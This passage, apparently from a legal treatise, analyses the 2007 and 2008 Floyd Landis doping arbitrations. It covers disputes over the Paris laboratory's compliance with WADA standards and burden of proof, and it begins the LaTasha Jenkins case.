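To prove a departure from the Standard, Landis needed the laboratory's records, and he had trouble getting them. He asked for the raw electronic data, the operating procedures, the maintenance logs and the documents behind the criteria for a positive result. USADA replied that the Standard did not require a laboratory to hand over anything outside its documentation package. Landis's lawyers pointed out that USADA's own protocol let an arbitrator order more. The panel ordered USADA to produce some of the documents, and the panel's scientific expert, Francesco Botrè, copied the raw data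 and supervised new calculations from them. Both sides said nobody had produced such files in a doping case before. The majority refused to let Landis's lawyers question the analysts under oath before the hearing.

### One ion instead of three

Landis won outright only on the T/E result. A WADA Technical Document stated that a laboratory monitoring selected ions "must" acquire at least three diagnostic ions, but the Paris laboratory had confirmed Landis's ratio with ion 432 alone.

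Three arguments favoured the laboratory. The document presented its criteria as examples, which suggests that a laboratory could choose others. The laboratory also held ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for the procedure it had used. And since everyone's urine contains testosterone, one ion might be enough to recognise it. The majority rejected all three. It read the sentence about ions as a requirement, held that ISO accreditation mattered only where WADA's texts left a point open, and said that any exception for testosterone would have had to be clear in the document.

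The burden therefore shifted to USADA. Landis's lawyers said USADA had introduced no evidence that the missing ions had not affected the result, and the majority held in one sentence that USADA had not met its burden. The majority dismissed the T/E charge but made clear that it was not finding Landis's ratio normal.

USADA might have had a case on this point. To raise a true ratio of 4 to the reported 11, another compound would have had to make up about 64 per cent of the testosterone peak. But the close agreement between the laboratory's repeated runs would not have ruled this out, because the same compound would have been present in every run. Results for two more ions would have been much better evidence. According to Goldberger and its own exhibits, the laboratory had acquired at least three ions, but it did not monitor them in the confirmation.

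Landaluce had also won because the organisation did not explain how a proved departure from laboratory standards had affected his result. That ended his case, but Landis still had to answer the isotope result.

### A late instrument check

An isotope instrument should give the same carbon reading for a steroid whether the sample contains a little of it or a lot, a property called linearity. The laboratory's written procedure required a monthly linearity check, but staff checked the instrument on 26 June 2006 and not again until 31 July, 35 days later. USADA admitted the lapse.

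The majority treated this as an indirect departure. The Standard did not discuss linearity, so ISO/IEC 17025 governed it, and the laboratory's accreditation under that standard covered its written procedures. This reading was generous to Landis, because under another clause of the Standard, its references to ISO requirements were for general quality control and did not apply when a panel judged a particular finding. USADA had relied on this clause in the dispute over documents. The majority quoted it in full but did not reconcile it with the ruling on linearity.

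USADA then had to prove that the late check was harmless, and the majority held that USADA had done so. The instrument had passed its checks in June and July. The laboratory ran the isotope test on the A sample about four weeks after the June check and on the B sample four days after the July check. Landis's expert Meier-Augenstein accepted that the instrument had also measured a control mixture correctly on the days in question. Brenna added that the peaks for 5-alpha-androstanediol and its reference steroid were about the same size, so linearity would hardly affect the comparison between them.

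The majority also relied on a positive result that newer software had produced from the same raw data. This was weak evidence compared with the control mixture, because a new calculation could not remove any error in the original instrument's measurements.

### How much USADA had to prove

The majority said USADA had proved the late check harmless on the balance of probability, "as required by Article 18". But Article 18 of the UCI (2005) rules puts the burden of proof on the organisation without specifying a standard. Article 16 sets comfortable satisfaction as the standard for proving a violation, and applies the balance of probability only to facts the rider has to prove.

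WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2003* (2003) is more explicit. Its comment on Article 3.2.1 requires the organisation to prove to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction" that the departure did not change the result. The UCI had adopted the Code but did not print this comment beside its own Article 18. The majority was probably wrong to find the lower standard in Article 18. It could perhaps have argued that Article 16 sets the higher standard only for the violation as a whole, leaving the standard for a single fact open, but that would not explain why it found the lower standard in Article 18, and the comment gives the standard for that fact anyway.

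The mistake probably did not change the ruling on linearity, because the control readings were strong evidence, but it could decide a closer case. If a panel thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a departure was harmless, the organisation would win under the majority's standard but probably lose under the Code's. The majority did not name a standard when it ruled on the other two departures.

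### Corrected records and the word "should"

Under WADA's Technical Document on the chain of custody, an analyst correcting a laboratory record should put a single line through the mistake, then initial and date the change. White-out and erasures that hid the original entry were not acceptable. Landis's lawyers alleged 39 errors in the file. The majority found improper crossings-out, missing dates and initials, and a page with the wrong sample number. Goldberger said the pattern of mistakes would make him distrust the results.

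The majority agreed that the laboratory had departed from the Standard, so USADA had to show that the errors were harmless. The majority said USADA could do this by proving that the laboratory had been testing Landis's urine throughout and that the documents related to it. USADA showed that analysts had identified the sample correctly each time they put it on an instrument. Two other sample numbers in dispute belonged to real samples that had both tested negative, so a mix-up with either would not explain a positive result. The errors also concerned the T/E test, which the majority had already thrown out. The majority held that the errors had not caused the finding, but called them "sloppy practice" and warned that a similar error could lead to a future finding being dismissed.

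This ruling shows how easily an athlete could shift the burden of proof under the 2003 wording. The later wording, which appears in New Zealand's version of the rule (the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*), would also have required Landis to show that the corrections could reasonably have caused the finding. Missing initials seem unlikely to have done so.

Landis had less success when he used the same document to challenge the chain of custody. Cynthia Mongongu, one of the laboratory's analysts, testified that she had given the A bottle to a colleague, Esther Cerpolini, at 11.25 on 22 July 2006, but the records did not show this handover. The majority disregarded her testimony, partly because she was recalling the event almost ten months later and there had been some confusion in translation. It had checked the original records with Botrè's help and was satisfied that it could trace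 the sample, though not easily.

The majority added that the laboratory had no duty to record this transfer even if it took place. The bottle was in a restricted part of the building, and the document said only that staff "should" make an entry when possession changes. The majority reasoned that the drafters would have written "shall" or "must" if they had meant to impose a duty.

But the instructions on corrections also said "should", and the majority still treated failure to follow them as a departure. The document also stated that the chain of custody "shall be a continuous record" of who possessed a sample. The majority quoted this sentence earlier in its award but left it out when quoting the passage again to support its ruling. There is a good argument that Landis proved a fourth departure here.

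Landis would probably still have lost on the point. The majority's alternative reason was that the B analysis had confirmed the result, so a gap in the record for the A bottle could not have caused the finding. De Boer had watched the B analysis on his behalf, raised no objection about custody and signed a statement that the laboratory worked in a "transparent and professional way". The separately sealed B bottle gave a very similar isotope result, which is strong evidence that nobody had mixed up or contaminated the A sample.

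### Objections without a rule behind them

The majority rejected most of Landis's other objections to the isotope test without requiring USADA to prove anything, because it found that the laboratory had not broken a rule.

| Landis's objection | Why the majority found no departure |
|---|---|
| A steroid's retention times differed by up to 7.2 per cent between the two instruments | WADA's tolerance of 1 per cent did not apply between different types of instrument, and each instrument met it separately |
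| The carbon reading for the time marker was outside its expected range in 4 of 16 runs | The laboratory used the marker only for timing, and no rule required an accurate carbon reading |
| The control mixture contained no urine | No WADA document required it, and urine would have added an unknown amount of the same steroids |
| Analysts left gaps of up to five hours between runs | Neither the Standard nor the laboratory's procedures required continuous runs |
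| Overlapping peaks made the carbon readings unreliable | The Standard said a method "should" avoid interference, which did not make it compulsory |

On two of these points, the majority also explained why the result would still have stood. The largest error in the time marker was 1.18 parts per thousand, too little to bring the 5-alpha-androstanediol gap below WADA's limit of 3. If both steroids had been wrong by that much in opposite directions, the gap in the A sample would have fallen from 6.14 to 3.78, still above the limit but just short of the 3.8 that the laboratory required after allowing for uncertainty. Brenna testified that overlapping peaks would have made Landis's result look less like doping. Meier-Augenstein had claimed the opposite, but the majority found him mistaken.

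Landis's experts came from research and forensic laboratories, which apparently worked to stricter standards. The accredited laboratories in Montreal and at UCLA also recorded every transfer of a bottle. Goldberger thought this was better practice. The majority agreed but could not hold the Paris laboratory to a requirement that WADA had not made. The majority also questioned whether the system was fair, asking, "Is too much leniency being extended by the presumption?" It left that question to others because answering it was outside its powers.

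The leniency came partly from the Standard itself. If WADA had required laboratories to record every transfer, Landis could have proved a departure under the same presumption. A different burden of proof would not have helped him much on this point, because the parties mostly agreed about what the laboratory's documents contained and disagreed about what WADA required.

### Recalculating the isotope results

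Turning the instrument's signal into a carbon reading requires deciding where each peak starts and ends and how much background signal to subtract. Software can do this automatically, but the laboratory's analysts had adjusted the settings by hand. Landis's lawyers argued that the analysts had broken a rule requiring an audit trail for changes to reported data. Christiane Ayotte, the director of the Montreal laboratory, testified that the rule did not cover adjustments made during analysis, before the laboratory reported anything. The majority agreed and noted that the laboratory had kept printouts.

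In May 2007 Botrè supervised new calculations from the raw data at the Paris laboratory, with experts from both sides present. The analyst who had first processed the data worked without looking at the original documentation. They used four methods:

- the original software, with manual adjustment;
- the original software, with automatic subtraction of the background;
- the original software, with no manual adjustment and no subtraction;
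- newer software on a new instrument.

In both samples, all four methods put Landis's 5-alpha-androstanediol gap above 3, and the newer software gave the largest gaps. The results for the other metabolites were less consistent. For example, the androsterone gap was slightly below 3 in the A sample when the background was not subtracted, and two of the methods put the 5-beta-androstanediol gap slightly above 3 in the B sample.

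The clean control urine also gave some results that were positive by WADA's criterion. With automatic subtraction, its gap rose from 1.59 to 3.65 in the run for the A sample and from 1.6 to 3.45 in the run for the B sample. The newer software also gave a gap above 3 in the B run.

Landis's lawyers argued that a control could not validate the test if the control's own result changed by about 2 depending on how it was calculated. They also said the analyst had tried and failed more than 20 times to reproduce the laboratory's original figures. Davis, a mass spectrometry specialist who testified for Landis, said the staff blamed this on being unable to save their settings, although the software would have saved them automatically.

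Botrè drew the opposite conclusion from the control. He considered the laboratory's manual method sound and more reliable because manual adjustment gave a normal result for clean urine and automatic subtraction did not. The majority accepted this, and noted that all but two of the recalculated values differed from the originals by no more than the laboratory's stated uncertainty.

Botrè's argument is reasonable, since a control is meant to show whether a method gives the right answer. But an analyst who knows which sample is the control also knows the right answer, and can adjust the peaks until the result looks normal. A manual method therefore needs a full record of the adjustments, and the laboratory could not provide one electronically.

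The majority's own answer to the control problem was weaker. It said the inconsistent results did not concern 5-alpha-androstanediol, the compound behind the positive finding, but according to Botrè's report, which the majority reproduced, they did.

Even so, the new calculations favour USADA overall. The largest change in the control was 2.06. If an error of that size had inflated Landis's original gaps, the true values would have been 4.08 and 4.33, still above 3.8. Automatic subtraction also produced larger gaps in the control than manual adjustment did, so there is no sign that manual adjustment made clean urine look positive.

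### Small errors and other evidence

Landis also asked the panel to consider the laboratory's errors together. The laboratory had no manual for the isotope instrument. Davis testified that staff had mistaken a power light for a pressure warning, and Landis's lawyers said they had run the newer instrument without removing its lifting rings. During the A analysis, the pressure in the original instrument was slightly above its recommended limit. Davis concluded that the two analysts he had observed did not understand their equipment. Brenna replied that a pressure fault would have shown up in the control mixture, and that none had.

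The majority admitted "some cause for concern" and thought the laboratory's training was less rigorous than it would have expected. But Landis had conceded that these errors did not break any particular rule, and the majority held that they did not affect the finding.

The presumption makes this kind of argument difficult, because a panel considers each alleged departure separately. Suppose an athlete alleges five unrelated departures and the panel thinks each one 30 per cent likely. The athlete has proved none of them, yet there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one occurred. Shifting the burden on that basis would be hard, since the organisation would not know which departure to answer. But the panel must also be comfortably satisfied that the athlete committed a violation, and it could weigh signs of general incompetence in deciding that, a possibility the majority hardly considered.

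USADA had other evidence. In April 2007 the laboratory ran the isotope test on the B samples from Landis's seven other Tour tests, mixed with three samples from elsewhere so that the analysts would not know which were his. Four of the seven showed some sign of synthetic testosterone. The majority had allowed these tests only as supporting evidence and did not base its decision on them. Greg LeMond, a three-time Tour winner, testified that Landis had in effect confessed to him by telephone. Landis denied it, and the majority found that the conversation was not an admission.

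### Campbell's dissent

Campbell had been a world champion in freestyle wrestling, according to McRae's *Olympian now contends in the litigation arena*. He would have cleared Landis. In his dissent in *United States Anti-Doping Agency v. Floyd Landis* (American Arbitration Association, 2007), he wrote that he wanted to safeguard athletes' interests.

His best argument concerned the order of the isotope runs. Analysts run an athlete's sample in a sequence with several controls, and good control readings are a reason to trust only the results from that sequence. Campbell found from the laboratory's documents that it had combined runs from different sequences for both the A and the B samples. Nobody could tell where some of the runs came from, because the laboratory had deleted the data. He concluded that Landis had proved a departure from the rules on audit trails and complete records. USADA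 then had to prove that the departure was harmless, and Campbell wrote that it had offered no evidence. He cited the Landaluce decision, in which the UCI had lost for the same reason.

The majority did not properly answer this. It treated the evidence about deleted data as an allegation of conspiracy and rejected it because the analysts had not known whose sample they were testing. But a laboratory can break a record-keeping rule without conspiring against anyone, and the majority never ruled on whether this laboratory had broken one. USADA could have pointed to the good control readings and the similar results from the two bottles, but a deleted run might have contained a bad control, and only the analysts knew what had happened to the data. If Campbell read the documents correctly, the deleted data provided the strongest ground in the case for acquitting Landis under the 2003 wording.

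He also doubted that a laboratory that had not done the fairly simple T/E test properly could be trusted with the much harder isotope test. The worry is natural, but the ruling on the ions found that a safeguard was missing and did not establish that the T/E ratio was wrong.

According to Campbell, the laboratory's first report on the B sample listed both androsterone and 5-alpha-androstanediol as positive, even though the androsterone gap was below 3.8. Mongongu testified that the laboratory had not counted androsterone, but Campbell considered this testimony self-serving. He wondered whether the laboratory would have reported the sample if it had realised that only one metabolite was positive. Landis had asked how many positive metabolites the laboratory required, and it had replied only that it followed WADA's criterion. The Australian and UCLA laboratories each required two.

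This did not prove that the laboratory had departed from the Standard in the remaining isotope finding, but Campbell also asked whether USADA had met its overall burden of proof. He could not be comfortably satisfied that Landis had doped when other accredited laboratories would have reported the same figures as negative. The presumption still allowed him to ask this, because a panel can accept that a laboratory followed the Standard and still doubt that its result proves doping.

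Campbell found further reasons for doubt in Landis's other samples. The four that showed signs of synthetic testosterone in the new tests had T/E ratios of 2.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 1. Amory testified that if testosterone had raised Landis's ratio to 11 after Stage 17, it should have raised it on those days too. Don Catlin, the founder of the UCLA laboratory and a witness for USADA, called Landis's steroid profile over the previous four years "very ordinary". This evidence counts against long-term use and is a reason for caution about the later tests, but it does not rule out a single dose before Stage 17. Campbell also wrote that the laboratory had kept Landis's experts out of parts of the new tests, against the panel's order.

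Campbell gave little weight to USADA's experts, partly because he doubted the independence of laboratory directors. He ended by proposing that laboratories be strictly liable for breaking the rules and for bad scientific practice, as athletes are for banned substances. If this meant that any departure would void a finding, laboratories would have a strong reason to follow the Standard closely, but an athlete could also be cleared over a minor lapse, such as an instrument check done a few days late. Campbell did not need strict liability to acquit Landis, because in his view USADA had failed to prove that the mixed and deleted runs were harmless.

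## The 2008 Landis appeal and its aftermath

Landis appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in October 2007. A new panel of David Williams of New Zealand (chair), David Rivkin of the United States and Jan Paulsson of France heard five days of evidence in New York in March 2008 and dismissed the appeal on 30 June. Zalewski (2008), in *CAS delivers final blow to Landis legal challenge*, contrasted their unanimous ruling with the split decision in 2007. The 2007 majority had found three departures from the Standard, but the new panel found none, so the burden of proof never shifted to USADA.

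### A new hearing on narrower ground

The court's rules give an appellant a completely new hearing. USADA wanted the panel to ask whether the first arbitrators had made a mistake, and its lawyer suggested using their decision as a guide to what mattered. Williams replied that it was not for his panel to decide whether they had been right or wrong. Landis could therefore reargue every point he had lost, but he also had to prove again the departures he had already proved.

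The T/E result was no longer in dispute, so the appeal focused on the isotope test. Landis still submitted a list of 17 issues, most of them familiar from the first hearing. The panel refused to hear two late arguments, about custody of the bottle on the day of the race and the time it reached the laboratory, because they fell outside his grounds of appeal. It did hear two others that he had not raised in 2007, one that part of the laboratory's method was not accredited and one about the columns in the two instruments.

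Both sides agreed that the columns in the two instruments had to be the same, because analysts match the peaks from one instrument with those from the other. The laboratory's documents named a different column for the first instrument. A service engineer explained that he always fitted his own column to test that instrument and put the laboratory's back when he finished. He did not remember this visit, but said he must have changed the column back. Landis pointed out that the entries in the maintenance log were out of date order and all in one person's handwriting, and alleged forgery.

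The panel accepted that somebody had failed to correct the name of the column in the records. Corinne Buisson of the Paris laboratory gave better evidence for this than the engineer's usual habits. She testified that a different column would have visibly changed the retention times of the known steroids in the control mixture, and that the analysts would have noticed.

### Whether the method was accredited

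The French accreditation committee, COFRAC, had approved the laboratory's isotope method effective 1 May 2006. The certificate did not list the sub-method that analysts used on the first instrument to identify the steroids. It also gave the measurement uncertainty as 20 per cent, while the laboratory had applied 0.8 parts per thousand to Landis's results. COFRAC corrected the certificate to 0.8 parts per thousand in December 2006, after Landis pointed out the discrepancy in his case.

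Landis argued that an unaccredited method should not benefit from the presumption of compliance. The Code's wording was against him, since Article 3.2.1 covers the work of any WADA-accredited laboratory and does not mention the accreditation of individual methods. But the Court of Arbitration for Sport described the presumption as covering laboratories "accredited for a particular test" and answered the argument on its merits. On that reading, the presumption would not apply if an athlete showed that a laboratory had used a method outside its accreditation.

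The panel found that COFRAC had accredited the whole method. An auditor visited on 9 and 10 February 2006, after the laboratory had sent the written procedure for the sub-method and the study behind the 0.8 figure. According to USADA, other procedures within the isotope method were also missing from the certificate because they were all parts of one accredited method. Robin Leguy of the laboratory stated that the correction applied from 1 May. Landis chose not to cross-examine him, and the panel accepted Leguy's evidence. ANADO concluded that tribunals are likely to believe an unchallenged witness.

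This seems the right outcome on the uncertainty figure. The study already existed when the auditor came, so the laboratory did not invent 0.8 to make its result positive, and the result would have been positive even at 20 per cent. The omission of the sub-method is slightly harder to dismiss, because USADA did not call the auditor as a witness, and he was best placed to say what COFRAC had meant to approve.

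### Using accreditation as evidence

Accreditation gave the laboratory the benefit of the presumption. The panel then used it a second time, as evidence that disputed practices complied with the Standard:

- On quality controls, it noted that the auditor had seen no deficiency in the types of control the laboratory used.
- On matching peaks by eye, it considered it significant that the auditor had watched the analyst Claire Frelat do this and had raised no concern.
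- On manual adjustment of the peaks, it reasoned that the auditor, who had read the procedure and watched Frelat follow it, "would surely have noted a deficiency".

This risks circularity, because the presumption already gives a laboratory credit for passing its audits. In return, the athlete may prove that a particular practice broke the rules. If the laboratory can answer that the auditors approved the practice, the athlete must overcome the same audits twice. Landis also could not ask the auditor whether they had considered the clauses he relied on. He argued that Frelat had not finished her training in February and had worked only on clean urine by then, so her demonstration may not have shown much about a real case. The panel replied that she was competent to do her assigned tasks.

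The 2007 ruling on the T/E test had already shown that an accredited laboratory can still depart from the applicable standard. The majority was not entirely consistent, since it also mentioned accreditation when it approved the laboratory's control mixture.

The best reply is that the presumption decides who loses if the panel remains undecided, and does not prevent either side from offering evidence on the same point. USADA said the auditor had compared the laboratory's procedure with the Standard clause by clause. The auditor did this months before Landis's test and had no stake in his case. The comparison is relevant to whether the written procedure complied, although it cannot show whether analysts followed that procedure in July. The panel used the audit mainly to assess the written procedure, and it also had testimony from several experts on each practice.

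The auditor's silence is stronger evidence of compliance if auditors usually catch such faults. Suppose that, on the other evidence, a panel thinks a procedure is equally likely to comply or not. Silence lowers the chance of a breach from 50 to about 9 per cent if an auditor would notice a breach nine times in ten, but only to about 41 per cent if the auditor would notice three times in ten. Nobody gave the 2008 panel such a detection rate, so the word "surely" was too strong. The panel could properly count the audit as some evidence for the laboratory, but it needed to rely mainly on the experts.

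### The late check, again

The panels disagreed about the laboratory's monthly linearity check. According to Landis, the laboratory found a record of an August 2006 check about three weeks after the first award. Frelat testified that staff had overlooked it when gathering documents for the first hearing. Landis called it a likely forgery because it was in a different folder from the other checks and had a different kind of file name. The appeal panel believed Frelat and held that, with this record, the laboratory had complied with its procedure.

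But the gap that the American Arbitration Association panel had identified was the 35 days between the June and July checks, which an August record does not fill. The majority considered that gap too long because it read "monthly" as requiring a check every 30 days. An August check solves the problem only if "monthly" means once in each calendar month. On that reading, August was the only month missing, since June, July and September already had checks. The 2008 panel apparently read the word this way, but it did not explain why or mention the 35 days.

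Either reading of "monthly" is reasonable, and the calendar reading is probably closer to how most people use the word. The choice between them decided whether Landis had proved a departure, although it concerned one word in a laboratory's manual, not how well the instrument worked.

The new panel had better evidence on that question than the old one. Jeanine Jumeau, who wrote the instrument's software and parts of its manual, calculated that non-linearity could have changed Landis's result by at most 0.03 parts per thousand if the instrument met a specification of 0.4. His A sample had exceeded the laboratory's limit by 78 times that amount. Landis argued that the correct specification was 0.3 and that the instrument had not met it. Even if he was right, only an error far larger than any in dispute would have mattered.

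### Complying with "concepts"

The two panels also disagreed about the laboratory's untidy corrections. The 2007 majority had treated them as a departure from WADA's Technical Document on the chain of custody. The 2008 panel held that a laboratory had to comply with the "concepts" in that document but not follow it literally. It found that the corrections had neither confused the identity of the sample nor covered up errors.

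The word "concepts" comes from the Standard, which required a laboratory's custody procedures to incorporate the concepts in the Technical Document. The 2007 majority had quoted this clause and relied on it to reject Landis's complaint about transfers of the bottle, but did not apply it to the corrections. The 2008 panel was more consistent on this point, because the instructions on transfers and corrections are in the same document.

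The ruling has two difficulties. First, the Standard incorporated Technical Documents once WADA issued them, which suggests that laboratories had to obey their actual terms. Second, the instruction not to use white-out or erasures that hide the original entry leaves little to interpret. A laboratory might design its own forms and still respect the concept of a legible correction, but it is hard to see how the unreadable entries Campbell found in the file did so.

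The ruling also affected the burden of proof. Whether a bad correction confused the identity of a sample is a question about harm, and the panel asked it when deciding whether there was a departure at all. This left the athlete to prove the harm. The 2003 article did not provide for that, although the result is sensible for a missing set of initials and the 2009 rule moved in the same direction.

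The effect should not extend to every Technical Document, because the clause about concepts covered only the chain of custody. A laboratory could not use it to excuse, for example, monitoring one ion where another document required three.

Landis also presented two records that gave overlapping times and different operators for the removal of his A bottle from the refrigerator. Myriam Garcia, the technician who had filled in one of them, said she had confused two colleagues with the surname Martin. The panel accepted her explanation and that of other staff because the Technical Document allowed testimony to complete the chain of custody. The 2007 majority had disregarded Mongongu's testimony because it held that testimony could fill gaps in good records but not undermine them. Together, the two rulings let a laboratory use staff testimony to correct its records but limited an athlete's use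 of such testimony to challenge them.

### Runs that analysts had overwritten

Campbell's dissent had relied heavily on deleted data. On appeal Landis again argued that the analysts had discarded isotope runs they considered wrong and saved new ones under the same numbers. USADA now said that Frelat had repeated some control runs because of mistakes such as forgetting to centre a peak or close a valve. The panel called the testimony about this practice credible, but dealt with it in a footnote.

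In the main text of its decision, the appeal panel agreed with the 2007 majority that the audit-trail rule did not cover manual adjustments during the analysis. It held that WADA had written the rule to deter people from reworking data once they had produced it. This is a fair answer to the complaint about manual adjustment of peaks, but a weaker one to the complaint about overwritten runs, since a completed run is arguably data the laboratory has already produced.

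The panel added that Simon Davis, one of Landis's experts, had admitted that the original data were still in the electronic files. That is useful only for the runs that the laboratory kept. If an analyst replaced a run because of an open valve, the lost data were probably worthless, but after the overwriting the panel had to rely on the analysts' account of why the run was replaced.

### Departures that would have been harmless

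On most of the disputed points, the panel also ruled that even if the laboratory had departed from the Standard, the departure would not have caused the adverse analytical finding. These rulings covered the linearity check, the manual adjustment of peaks, overlapping peaks, custody of the bottle, the corrections and the failure to validate the one-metabolite criterion.

The panel's readings of "monthly" and "concepts" are open to dispute, but Landis would still have lost on these points if another tribunal had preferred the 2007 readings. USADA had also brought expert evidence on whether the alleged faults could have produced the result, which the UCI had failed to do in the Landaluce case.

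The panel supported some of these alternative rulings better than others. It based the ruling on linearity on a calculation. On overlapping peaks, it relied on experts who had examined the data and found any contaminant too small to have much effect. On custody, it reasoned that the bottle had never left the secure area, so a technician would have had to tamper with it deliberately, an idea it called "fanciful". A technician could also have mixed up two bottles by accident, but Landis did not dispute that the urine was his. On validation, the panel stated its conclusion in one sentence without giving reasons.

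The panel gave no such alternative ruling when it interpreted the audit-trail rule. The closest it came was to note that Botrè's reprocessing had still produced positive results, but he had worked from the files that survived. The panel also remarked that nobody had proved that the disordered entries in the column's maintenance log affected the finding, although the 2003 article never required an athlete to prove that. This error made no difference, because the panel had found no departure for USADA to answer.

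The 2008 panel considered the objections one at a time, as the 2007 majority had. Landis's lawyer, Maurice Suh, had criticised the majority's approach in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel strips Landis of his Tour de France title*. The 2008 panel found only "some minor procedural imperfections", so it had little reason to consider their combined effect.

### Experts with ties to WADA

Much of the appeal depended on which experts the panel believed, and the panel almost always preferred USADA's. Christiane Ayotte and Wilhelm Schänzer ran WADA-accredited laboratories in Montreal and Cologne. Brenna had received a research grant from WADA. Botrè, the neutral expert from the first hearing, also directed an accredited laboratory. Landis argued that these experts could not be independent, mainly because of the ethics code WADA imposed on its laboratories.

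Under the code, laboratories were not to provide testing services "in defense of an Athlete" in a doping case, or to engage in testing or expert testimony that would call into question the validity of work in the anti-doping programme. Landis's lawyers called these rules a code of silence. According to Campbell's dissent in the American Arbitration Association case, Ayotte had admitted she would not testify for an athlete even if she knew an accredited laboratory had made a mistake. Campbell also wrote that WADA had rebuked Catlin for giving evidence that helped an athlete, although USADA had asked him to testify.

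The 2007 majority answered that the code kept laboratories neutral and did not stop anyone from telling the truth. It noted that the code prohibited perjury, and thought it dangerous to assume that laboratory directors would lie under oath. Catlin had told the hearing that he would have stayed out of the case if he had thought the result was not positive. Ayotte had said that if she saw a problem that could change a laboratory's decision, she would find a way to tell the organisation responsible.

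Replying more fully in 2008, Ayotte acknowledged that she had never testified directly for an athlete contesting a result, but said she had advised the world athletics federation for years and had sometimes recommended against pursuing a case. She also said she had publicly disagreed with WADA and that it had never threatened her work. The panel found her objective, and considered that she and Brenna had their own interest in keeping a reputation for unbiased work. Both sides had agreed to Botrè's appointment, and neither had questioned him at the first hearing. Landis said he had dropped his objection to Botrè only because time was short.

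These answers deal well with the suggestion that the experts were dishonest, but not with the code's effect on the choice of witnesses. Serving laboratory directors appeared for USADA and could not readily appear for Landis. The panel then gave less weight to Goldberger's evidence on custody because his laboratory was not WADA-accredited and did not work under the Standard. An athlete could therefore find it difficult to hire experts with the most relevant experience, and then have their evidence count for less because the available experts lacked it.

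The disadvantage was partial. De Boer, a former laboratory director, had already worked for Landis. Landis did not call him at the appeal. He said that de Boer knew less about isotope testing than his other witnesses and that money was limited. USADA also relied on experts who were not directors. Jumeau had written the software, and a Dr Matthews had belonged to the group that invented the technique. Even if the panel had ignored every witness with a WADA connection, it would still have heard strong evidence for the result.

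### Criticism of Landis's side, and the bill

The panel harshly criticized Landis's own experts and found much merit in USADA's complaint that they had "crossed the line" and acted mostly as advocates. In his expert statement, a witness named Goodman had copied whole passages, including the mistakes, from a brief the lawyers had written months before he joined the case. Several statements contained the same sentence calling it morally and ethically wrong to punish Landis on this evidence. Goldberger admitted that the lawyers had written that sentence.

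Davis had accused the laboratory of covering up its errors to establish a violation. When Paulsson asked whether he had proof, Davis said he did not think the staff had set out to mislead anyone. Williams suggested that Davis had just corrected his statement, and Davis replied that he stood by it.

Landis's lawyers alleged in their closing brief that the laboratory had produced at least four fraudulent documents. The panel found no evidence of fraud and criticised the lawyers for rarely putting the allegation to the people they accused. One supposed forgery was a log of reference solutions for the T/E test. The technician who kept it, Agnès Gaillard, said she had only recopied it. Landis's lawyers had asked that she be available at both hearings but did not question her at either. The panel quoted the defence's announced plan to "take down the French lab in an embarrassing way" and said the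 lawyers should have dropped it once the evidence failed to support it.

The appeal panel ordered Landis to pay USADA $100,000 towards its legal costs, which the first panel had not done. Zalewski reported that the case had cost the two sides several million dollars, so the award covered only a small part of the expense. ANADO thought it was probably the most expensive anti-doping litigation in history. The panel made the award because all of Landis's defences had failed, some were "barely arguable", and he had pursued allegations of misconduct without enough evidence. It also cited the witnesses he had required to come to New York and then not called. USADA estimated that bringing nine such witnesses cost about $60,000.

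Those are good reasons to penalise a party for how it conducted a case. The panel also criticised Landis for repeating every challenge that the first arbitrators had rejected. This criticism is less persuasive, because the panel had itself insisted that their decision did not bind it. An athlete who must find a departure in a laboratory's files often cannot know in advance which objection will succeed, and Landis's broad attack in 2007 had defeated the T/E charge. USADA argued that allowing such a defence to go unchecked would make it ruinously expensive to bring a case against a famous athlete. The cost is also a problem for athletes, few of whom could have paid for even one of these hearings.

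The panel did reject USADA's request for the ban to start later. USADA had asked for this because Landis rode the Leadville 100, a mountain bike race in Colorado, in August 2007. The panel held that he had reasonably treated the race as a local fundraising event, and it kept the original end date of 29 January 2009.

### The court case and the defence fund

Landis could have appealed to the Swiss federal court, but in September 2008 he went to an American one and asked for a jury trial. He also wanted the court to cancel his suspension and the loss of his Tour title, according to velovortmax's cycling blog post *floyd landis usada settle lawsuit* (2008). Cyclingnews' *Landis takes case to US federal court* (2008) reported that USADA would not let him race until he paid the $100,000, and that it was unclear whether the court would accept jurisdiction.

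The two sides settled in early December, without an American court having ruled on whether the arbitrators were right. The settlement was "with prejudice", so Landis could not bring the same claims again. Trust but Verify's *Inquiring minds would like to know* (2008), a post on a blog sympathetic to Landis, complained that neither side had commented publicly on the terms. Landis returned to racing at the Tour of California in February 2009. USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, told the New York Times that Landis had agreed to pay the $100,000 in instalments, according to velovortmax's *floyd landis rides again* (2009).

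Landis later faced criminal fraud charges for raising money from the public for his defence while falsely claiming he had never used performance-enhancing drugs. The cycling website road.cc reported that he reached an agreement with American prosecutors in 2012 that required him to repay $478,354 to more than 1,700 donors. The prosecutors dropped the charges when the agreement ended, although he had repaid only $10,000 by then.

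Learning that an athlete doped at some point makes a disputed finding more likely to be correct, because a rider who has used testosterone before is more likely to have used it in a particular race. But doping at other times does not prove the offence for which the panels punished Landis.

Even a full confession would not have shown that the laboratory followed the Standard, because a careless analyst can still get the right answer. It also would not have shown how far to trust the laboratory's next positive result. The risk to an innocent athlete depends on how often the laboratory reports clean urine as positive, and confessions from athletes who doped cannot show that rate. To measure it, someone has to send the laboratory samples known to be clean, without telling the analysts, and count the positive results.

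## Cases the laboratories lost, and the 2009 change to the rule

Between Landis's two defeats, the American sprinter LaTasha Jenkins won a case with much weaker facts. Two accredited laboratories had found a banned steroid in her urine using two different tests, and her own expert agreed that the data showed the steroid. Her lawyers were the director of a university law clinic in Indiana and four students. In December 2007, three arbitrators set aside her results because both laboratories had broken the different-analyst rule, which had also decided the Landaluce case.

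### LaTasha Jenkins

Jenkins gave her sample on 22 July 2006, after winning a 100-metre race in Heusden, Belgium. The laboratory in Ghent reported 19-norandrosterone, which the body produces from the steroid nandrolone. It measured an average of 7.8 nanograms per millilitre in the A sample and 12.3 in the B sample, and the limit was 2. A second laboratory, in Cologne, ran the isotope test on both samples. According to USADA, the carbon readings differed from those of Jenkins's natural steroids by about 10 parts per thousand, against a criterion of 3.

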